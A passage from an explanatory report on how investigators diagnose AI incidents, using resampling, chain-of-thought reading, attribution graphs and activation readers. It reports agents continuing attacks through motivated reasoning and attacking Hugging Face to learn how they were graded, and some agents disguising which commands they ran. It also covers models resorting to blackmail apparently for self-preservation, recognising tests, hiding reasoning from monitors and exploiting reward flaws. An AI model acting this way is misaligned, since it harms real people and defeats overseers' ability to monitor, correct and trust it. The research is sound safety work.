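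A lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for the attack. The researchers prefer to explain it as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave that answer more often the longer an attack went on, and new evidence does not seem to explain the trend. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool outputs from 25 runs and found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and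 evidence for a connection in only one.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. In the main comparison, six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An investigator who questions a model should try several wordings before relying much on the answers.

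Järviniemi and colleagues had the full chain of thought and could run the model without its usual cybersecurity filters, but they don't report examining its activations or weights. They acknowledge that they relied heavily on text from the models they were investigating, with no clear way to verify it, and that their evidence about how training caused the behaviour is indirect. They also say they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

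The re-runs don't show what the model represented while it was attacking. It may have represented the maintainer as a real person but written as if the maintainer were simulated, or it may have represented the maintainer as simulated while working on the task and as real only when asked. Anthropic found a similar bias in its own assessment of related incidents. Both possibilities could produce the same transcripts, but they might call for different repairs.

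### Weak points of edited transcripts

The summary that Mythos 5 continued from described an attack in progress, and even after the edits it still listed the next stage as a task. This may explain some of the model's persistence. The "DO NOT ATTACK" section also contradicted the rest of the summary, and the researchers note that such instructions would normally come from the operator or user. Restarting from several earlier points would help distinguish a disposition to attack from a tendency to continue whatever the summary describes.

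The researchers replaced the words "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral terms in every version, including the control, which had no clarifications. The attacks continued without these misleading words, which makes their persistence more striking. But no group of samples kept the words, so the experiment cannot show how much they contributed to the original attack.

Handwritten edits can also be unrealistic. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which reasoning models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. They inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from another transcript had close to zero effect on average, and the models often ignored them or soon wrote over them. The researchers also restarted the model many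 times from the same point and kept the continuations in which it produced a sentence with the intended meaning on its own. Those sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail entirely.

Some sentences that the model did not write can still have large effects. In the forced-choice experiment, a sentence asserting that the agent's second-choice action was correct made the agent switch in 100% of cases when the original action had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% when the probability was 95% or higher. The effect was probably larger than in the blackmail experiment because this sentence named the answer and the agent had to choose immediately, while the blackmail models could keep reasoning. A weak effect from a handwritten edit may therefore mean that the edit was unconvincing rather than that the idea was unimportant.

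If an idea is deleted from the transcript, the model may write it again two sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea was absent from all of the remaining text, and only then measured the effect of removing it.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In the institute's larger simulated evaluation, which covered 100 invented scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation so often. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in the larger evaluation, and later Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or better at recognising tests. Resampling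 is more reliable for a pharmacy chatbot answering one ordinary question, because little in the transcript would suggest a test.

### When the investigators can only read

Resampling requires access to the model, which outside investigators may not have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

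The investigators' account of the agents' motives therefore rests on reading transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It examined 100 agents that had joined in the busiest period and found that 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would grade their work. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive.

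In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, though all the cases METR found were small tests. The agents showed no similar tendency to falsify their chains of thought, so in this incident the reasoning text may have been a better record than the log of actions.

Reading the transcripts produced a promising hypothesis that the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the grading program worked. They had already worked out the answers they needed, but they believed the program would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Telling the agents so and seeing whether they still attacked would test the hypothesis, but METR had no way to run that experiment on the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions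 METR wants a fuller inquiry to answer, including whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. That is hard to establish without running the model.

### How far to trust the chain of thought

A reason that appears in a chain of thought may have had little to do with the action. Macar and colleagues took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. They measured the importance of a sentence $S$ by comparing the outcomes $A$ with and without it:

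$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A \mid S \text{ absent})\;\|\;p(A \mid S \text{ present})\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of outcomes are identical and grows as they differ. For sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", it was only about 0.001 to 0.003 when the researchers kept the idea out of the remaining text. For a yes-or-no outcome that started at 50%, that is a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect, although an investigator who had only read the transcripts would probably have blamed self-preservation.

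In the opposite failure, a real cause never appears in the text. The same researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the note had an effect, and for each, a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the note. When they copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the note, the model still tended towards the wrong answer, and this tendency usually grew gradually as they copied more. With the note present, the model also wrote "Wait", a frequent sign that it is reconsidering, 30% less often.

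After replacing a document in the transcript, an investigator has to restart the model from a point before its reasoning. If a chatbot had reasoned before answering the methotrexate question, replacing the leaflet but keeping the reasoning would leave much of the leaflet's influence in place, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the leaflet was harmless.

Developers often provide only a summary of the chain of thought, which adds another source of error. When Järviniemi and colleagues used summarised reasoning, they found statements refusing to continue in 15% to 45% of transcripts, depending on the model. They think the summarising model wrote these refusals. An investigator with only the summaries might conclude that the agent had hesitated.

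Chains of thought also seem to be getting less informative in the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought supports monitoring in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The paper proposes five indicators, including readability and faithfulness, that would let outsiders follow the trend, but none of the three companies reports all five.

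OpenAI also found that just telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, and the company has seen no sign of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. Astra's reasoning may therefore be more informative in an ordinary incident than in those tests. But Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks than before with no chain of thought. If it acted without one, an investigator could still edit the prompt and count the results, but would have no reasoning to read.

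## Tracing the computation behind one output

Editing a transcript can show that the wrong leaflet made "daily" more likely, but not whether the model failed to represent methotrexate as a weekly drug or represented it that way but other influences were stronger. To find out, an investigator has to follow the computation from the prompt to the word "daily", usually by building an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most later tools use parts of this method or are designed to avoid one of its drawbacks.

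### Rewriting the model in readable parts

The layers that move information between token positions are called attention layers, and those that process it at a single position are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A transcoder is a second network that learns to do an MLP's job with parts that are easier to interpret. From the activations $x$ that enter the MLP, it computes a list of feature activations $a$, and from those it predicts the MLP's output $y$:

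$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices to bring $\hat{y}$ close to $y$, and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once. Without the penalty, the result would be no more readable than the original. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but on average only 235 were active on a token, few enough for a person to look up the texts that activate each one and name it.

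Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. This shortens the chains an investigator has to follow, because similar features often activate one another from layer to layer, and a single cross-layer feature can replace them. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But if the real model passes a concept along step by step, the shorter path won't show that.

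Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives the replacement model, which in March 2025 was a rough copy of the original. The largest version for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Such a copy might well write "weekly" where the original wrote "daily", so an investigator can't learn much from it about why the original wrote "daily".

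### Fitting the copy to one prompt

The remedy is a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. The investigator runs the original model on the recorded tokens and saves its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on every other, and its normalisation factors, which rescale the activations. The replacement model uses these saved values instead of computing its own. At every layer and token, the investigator also adds an error node, which holds the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. All the replacement model's activations and scores then match the original's exactly.

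The match proves very little because the error nodes guarantee it. A transcoder that had learned nothing would match just as well, since the error nodes would supply all of the MLPs' output. Even a good transcoder may compute the right values differently from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graph as a source of hypotheses.

The construction does make the arithmetic simple. With the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed, a feature affects later ones in proportion to its own activation. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

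$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source on this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly the source's output feeds the target, added up over every route through the frozen attention layers and the direct connections between layers. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its value before the threshold, and the edges that arrive at an output token add up to its score.

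Suppose that "daily" had a score of 3.0, with these contributions:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "daily" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for tablets taken every day | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Feature for "a frequency comes next" | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Error nodes | – | – | 0.9 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The two features account for 70% of the score and the error nodes for 30%. The unexplained share is larger than 30% if the features' own activations also depend on error nodes. Suppose the frequency feature traces back entirely to the prompt, but a quarter of the tablets feature's activation comes from error nodes in earlier layers. Then 0.35 of the 1.4 that the tablets feature contributes is also unexplained, which raises the unexplained part of the score to 1.25 out of 3.0, or about 42%. By a similar end-to-end measure, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence back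 to the prompt in one example graph, and 37% when they used a separate transcoder for each layer.

Real graphs also have negative edges, which lower the target's value, and these could help decide between the two explanations of the methotrexate reply. If the model represented methotrexate as a weekly drug but other influences outweighed that representation, the graph should contain a feature for weekly dosing with a negative edge to "daily", whereas if the model never represented this, there should be no such feature. A missing feature is weaker evidence than a present one, because the transcoder may have no feature for weekly dosing even if the model represented it. The representation's effect would then be in the error nodes, which in this example contribute more than the frequency feature does.

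### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Software prunes it by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths. By default, it keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but the pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Harder pruning loses more of the explanation. For one prompt that called for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared a graph of 236 nodes with one of 27. The completeness score, which measures the share of the important nodes' input that the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58.

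Researchers then group the surviving features. In another acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the answer. Grouping and naming features both take judgement. For two-digit addition, the researchers could check each feature against every possible problem, which is rarely possible, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on sample texts alone. They expected mislabelling to be worse for fuzzier subjects, such as refusals.

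The last step is to intervene on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and their graph included features for Texas as an intermediate step. When they suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A successful intervention supports only the step it tests, and a differently trained transcoder might produce a different graph.

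Lindsey and colleagues reported their success rate, about a quarter of prompts, for this version of the method. Later work has mostly made the graphs easier to produce and read, which doesn't necessarily raise the success rate. Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library released in 2025, and download transcoders for several small open models.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the computation through the MLP neurons of the model under investigation, so nobody has to train a transcoder to stand in for them. Earlier work with the same first author found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of trained features.

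The ADAG system also automates the grouping and naming of neurons. For each neuron, it computes which input tokens drive it and which output tokens it promotes, then clusters neurons that are similar in both respects. One language model describes each cluster, and a second tries to predict the cluster's behaviour from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour. On a graph for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of what drove each cluster scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of what each cluster promoted, ADAG scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison favours ADAG somewhat, because it could keep the best of 20 attempts.

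### Choosing what to explain

An attribution graph normally explains one token, which suits the methotrexate reply. But a harmful answer may be several paragraphs long, and an agent may do damage through a series of actions, so the investigator has to decide which token to trace.

One option is to trace the first token that went wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, took this approach to failures of small open models on four standard benchmarks covering instruction-following, maths, coding and agent tasks. They asked four language models to name the earliest token at which each answer went wrong, and people checked the cases in which at least two of the four agreed. On the three benchmarks with published agreement rates, at least two models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%.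 A difference of three positions can still matter a great deal to a trace. For example, three tokens before "daily", the chatbot was probably still writing the strength of the tablets.

The model may also have made its decision before it produced the first wrong token. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the final word, "rabbit", already active at the line break before the second line. Changing those features altered the ending only if the researchers did it at the line break. A graph for "rabbit" can reach back to the line break because it includes earlier positions. A graph is less helpful when the model has already written down its decision. If an agent writes that it will delete the old backups and then issues the delete command, a graph for the command will probably lead back to that sentence. The graph treats the sentence's words as given, so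 the investigator would do better to trace the sentence itself. Resampling from successive points can help to find the sentence by showing where the harmful action becomes much more likely.

Another option is to contrast the actual token with a safe one, such as "daily" with "weekly". Tan and colleagues required that replacing the wrong token with the alternative lead the model back to a correct answer. The wrong token's score also had to be higher by more than 1, which means the model gave it odds of at least 2.7 to 1 over the alternative. Only 17% of failures on the agent benchmark yielded such a pair, compared with about 20% for instruction-following and coding, and 41% for maths. On most of the benchmarks, the main reason was that the researchers could not find a replacement that corrected the answer.

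These models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and a more capable model might recover more often when one word is corrected. Even so, many failures may have no single decisive token. The rule may also be stricter than an investigator needs. When the researchers tried other plausible alternatives in 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same.

An investigator can also trace many tokens and combine the graphs. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk and Refusal*, a study of how language models answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts. For the tracing, they chose 20 responses that scored badly for inattention, such as missing signs of danger or distress, from three small models. They picked up to ten of the most distinctive words in each response, used circuit-tracer to draw a graph for each word, and merged the 165 graphs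 into one per response. A feature ranks high in the merged graph if it influenced many of the chosen words.

The merged graph covers more of the answer but may give too little weight to the part that mattered. The most distinctive words are not necessarily the harmful ones, and a feature that determined one dangerous word could rank below a feature that slightly supported all ten. Much of the harm in an inattentive response also comes from what the model failed to write, such as a question about whether the person was safe. A missing sentence has no token to trace, so it might work better to compare the first word of the actual response with the first word of one that addressed the danger.

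### Traces of failures

Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which copes with longer inputs than transcoders usually do. It takes the difference between two tokens' scores and passes it backward through the model's own layers, dividing it among the activations at each step. Each node in the resulting graph stands for everything the model computed at one layer and token, rather than a single feature, so the graph shows where an influence came from but not which concept carried it.

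Among 57 failures whose structure was examined in detail, a heatmap of the input tokens was enough to see a likely cause in 34, most often that the model had given too little weight to something relevant. In one case, the model was told to write a travel itinerary without commas but used one. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instructions had not made the model less likely to use one, whereas in a larger model the same word did.

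An investigator could have learned much the same by editing the instructions and rerunning the model, but might still save time by using the heatmap to choose which of several thousand tokens to edit. In a test on 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked tokens (fewer than two on average) stopped the error every time.

The heatmap gave no clue in the other 23 failures, so the researchers turned to graphs. In one case, which resembles the methotrexate puzzle, a model had to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names for a tonic in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened a bracket, but it wrote "First", apparently because it went on copying the instructions. In the graph, the influence of the bracket in the prompt rose sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded that of "First". Later layers then added more influence in favor of "First", which ended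 well ahead. The model seems to have registered the right continuation before later layers outweighed it, and prompt edits would not easily have revealed this.

Some failures remained unexplained even with a graph, especially in maths, where the error may depend on individual neurons that these graphs group together. Tan and colleagues also looked for recurring types among the 23. They got three rough groups, one with only three members, when they sorted the graphs by how support for the wrong token built up across the layers, but quite different groups when they sorted by where the support came from. An investigator therefore can't yet match a new graph against a catalogue of known failures. Two annotators agreed on the pattern of failure in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria, and in 83% of the coding cases afterward.

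Arora and colleagues got closer to a causal account of a harmful answer. They studied a prompt, found by an automated search, in which a hurried user is confused about some leftover pills. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes responds with dangerous advice. Earlier researchers had tested 150 variants of the prompt and found rates of harmful advice between 0% and 88.5%. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to trace the variants and sort the neurons into 20 clusters, then changed the activity of each cluster on the original prompt.

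Without intervention, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of samples. One cluster of 13 neurons, which ADAG labelled "pills safety redirect", seemed to act as a safeguard. When the researchers silenced it, the rate rose to 88%. Doubling the activity of another cluster, which responded to the user's complaint about earlier advice, raised the rate to 90%. Across the variants, harmful advice was more common where the safety cluster contributed less and the complaint cluster contributed more. This suggests that the prompt's wording weakened the model's existing safeguard.

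However, the interventions affected more than the harmful advice. Silencing the safety cluster made 21% of responses incoherent, compared with 5% normally. Silencing either of two other clusters stopped the harmful advice completely, which an investigator could mistake for proof of the cause. ADAG labelled one of these clusters "urgent medication reminders", but Arora and colleagues concluded that it was probably responsible for following instructions in general. The study also explains how often the model gives dangerous advice rather than why it gave a particular reply. At a rate of 28%, chance still determines which users receive that advice.

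OpenAI researchers took a related approach to misaligned answers in late 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but re-expresses the activations at one layer as features instead of predicting an MLP's output. They ranked the features by how much more each contributed to misaligned completions than to acceptable ones, then tested the top-ranked features by steering the model with them. Because this method pools many completions, it is better for finding what misaligned answers have in common than for explaining any one of them.

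Goel and colleagues reached a more tentative result with their merged graphs. In all three models, risk-related concepts were present, but the replies seemed to follow generic patterns. Features for hedging appeared in five of the six responses from Gemma 2 2B, while Llama 3.2 1B tended towards apologies and the format of an online forum. The researchers call the graphs descriptive rather than causal, and they did not intervene on these concepts.

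Some of these graphs also trace a different model from the one that wrote the response. No transcoders were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the researchers traced its responses through Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B ranked the word they were explaining first in only 38 of 70 cases. An investigator would find it hard to defend such a graph as an account of what happened inside the chatbot, though the substitution may be acceptable in exploratory research.

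The same study did obtain causal evidence with a simpler tool. The researchers identified a single direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and removed it from two other models. Explicit refusals to respond to people with suicidal thoughts fell from 19–31% to below 1%. But the proportion of responses flagged as risky rose in five of the six comparisons, so knowing the mechanism behind the refusals was not enough to make the models respond safely.

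### What the graphs leave out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose B, and the graph traced that answer to the letter B in the list of options. The graph did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, because that step affected the answer by directing attention to the correct option. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

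The methotrexate reply could easily be such a case. Suppose the retrieved leaflet said to take methotrexate weekly and a folic acid supplement daily. A graph might trace the reply's "daily" to the same word in the leaflet without explaining why the model drew on the line about folic acid, which is the question that matters. Arora and colleagues cite later work by Anthropic researchers that traces attention through interactions between features, but their own system takes the attention patterns as given.

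Graphs also normally show only active features, but an error may come from a feature that should have been active and wasn't. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented an answer about somebody it didn't know, an investigator has to find out what suppressed the "can't answer" features, which don't appear in the graph by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. An investigator of the pharmacy chatbot could compare the incident prompt with a version that reliably produces "weekly", and look for features that are active in only one of the two.

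Error nodes are likely to cause the most trouble in incident investigations, because incidents often involve unusual text and a transcoder works best on text like its training data. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a deliberately garbled request for malicious software, and it refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

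Long inputs are hard to trace because the number of active features grows with every token. Most published transcoder graphs are for short prompts. Tan and colleagues handled agent tasks with an average input of about 12,000 tokens, but only by treating everything at one layer and token as a single node. A long-running agent's input at the decisive moment may be far longer than the prompts in these studies, even when summaries replace parts of its history.

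The models in the failure studies were also small. Tan and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the largest model that Goel and colleagues traced was Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues repeated some analyses on a model with 32 billion parameters, but their medical case used one with 8 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it was Anthropic's lightweight one. If the pharmacy chain ran its chatbot on an open model with 8 billion parameters, it could draw a graph for "daily" with published tools. If it rented a large commercial model, only the developer could draw the graph, and would need either a transcoder for that exact version or a neuron-based method that still works at that size.

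## Reading what the model represented at a given moment

An attribution graph traces influences from the prompt to an output word. Other tools describe what a single activation contains, but not where that content came from or what the model did with it. In the methotrexate case, an investigator could apply one of these tools at "tablets", just before "daily", and look for any trace of weekly dosing. A clear trace would favour the explanation that the model represented the right schedule but other influences outweighed it. These tools read the original model's activations, so they may also help where a graph consists mostly of error nodes.

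### Probes, features and lenses

A linear probe gives a score for one property that the investigator has chosen in advance. It multiplies the activation $h$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To build a probe for weekly dosing, the investigator would collect activations from sentences about various drugs, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for weekly drugs and close to 0 for daily ones. The probe may instead detect something else the weekly drugs have in common. Several common weekly tablets treat osteoporosis and methotrexate treats arthritis, so a probe trained on them might respond to bones and joints. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activation contains the information, which the model may never have used.

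Probes also go out of date when the developer continues to train the model. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The model still represented the information, but in a different form, and a simple linear correction restored the probes' accuracy. An investigator should therefore check that a probe was fitted to the exact version of the model that wrote the reply.

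A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question in advance. It approximates the activation as a sum of a few feature directions $d_i$, each with a strength $a_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

The investigator gets a list of active features, which people or other models have labelled in much the same way as transcoder features. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts when the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this test cannot distinguish what a feature represents from something that tends to accompany it. As with a transcoder, there may also be no feature for the concept that matters.

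Lens methods compare an activation with the model's vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer and lists the words that would score highest. It needs no training, but it often gives gibberish for early layers, which represent things differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this:

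$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. $J_\ell$ measures how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

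If "weekly" ranked high in the middle layers at "tablets", that would be useful evidence, but the ranking doesn't show how words relate to each other, so "weekly" could come from "take weekly" or from "unlike weekly drugs". Because $J_\ell$ is an average over many prompts, the ranking shows what such an activation usually promotes rather than what it did in this reply. The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. The basic method covers only single tokens, though *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar readout for longer phrases.

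### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models that begin as copies of the model under investigation. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of one token, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only this description and estimates the original activation. Training reduces the average squared error

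$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. A penalty for departing from this style then kept the descriptions in ordinary English. The verbaliser therefore starts out as a summariser of the text, and an investigator should keep this in mind when reading its descriptions.

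The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 if it is perfect. The initial training on summaries gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were informative. They checked whether a reader could recover known facts from them, such as a user's occupation. Recovery improved with training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test with Opus 4.6). To check whether the two models were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only a little worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

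The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour changed. At the line break of the couplet that ends in "rabbit", the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. Opus 4.6 then stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

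The most practical test was an audit of a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found this root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3%. Sparse-autoencoder features revealed symptoms, such as a tendency to put chocolate in recipes, but not the cause.

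Activation oracles, a related tool, answer specific questions about an activation. They suit an investigator with a definite hypothesis, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one about a model's response to a user who wanted help bypassing electronic locks, and it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

Anthropic has released code for training NLAs, along with trained NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each describes activations from a single layer, and anyone can try them on the website Neuronpedia. If the pharmacy chain ran its chatbot on one of these models, an expert working for the patient could get a description of the activation at "tablets" without the developer's help.

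If the chain fine-tuned the model on its own data, the released NLA would not match it exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used an NLA to describe what fine-tuning had changed. They took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had the NLA describe the difference. This revealed the word for most of the models.

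### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs confabulate, meaning they describe things that are not there. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) compared descriptions from the four released NLAs with the text the models had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. One passage said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the passage as being about somebody's real name, but gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell".

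Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions' claims about the theme of a text were more often true than their claims about names, quotations or other details, and that most false claims were at least related to the text. The descriptions can therefore be informative as a whole. When Lek and colleagues gave another model only the description and ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the right one at least 96% of the time. A claim that the text doesn't support is also not always a mistake, because the model being described may have inferred it.

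More training does not seem to reduce false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs, and in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models it rose as the reconstructions improved. This is probably because a wrong name similar to the right one still moves the reconstruction closer to the target. Lek and colleagues therefore changed the reward to account for the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which reduced unsupported claims on Gemma-3-12B from 78% to 61%.

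A good reconstruction is weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of them clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed much information that was known to be present. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers began training an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary NLA, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's.

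Šekrst and Geld argue that the objective itself is at fault, because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine an NLA describing a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. The part an investigator would quote, about softening bad news, could then be false without affecting the score.

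### The Russian replies

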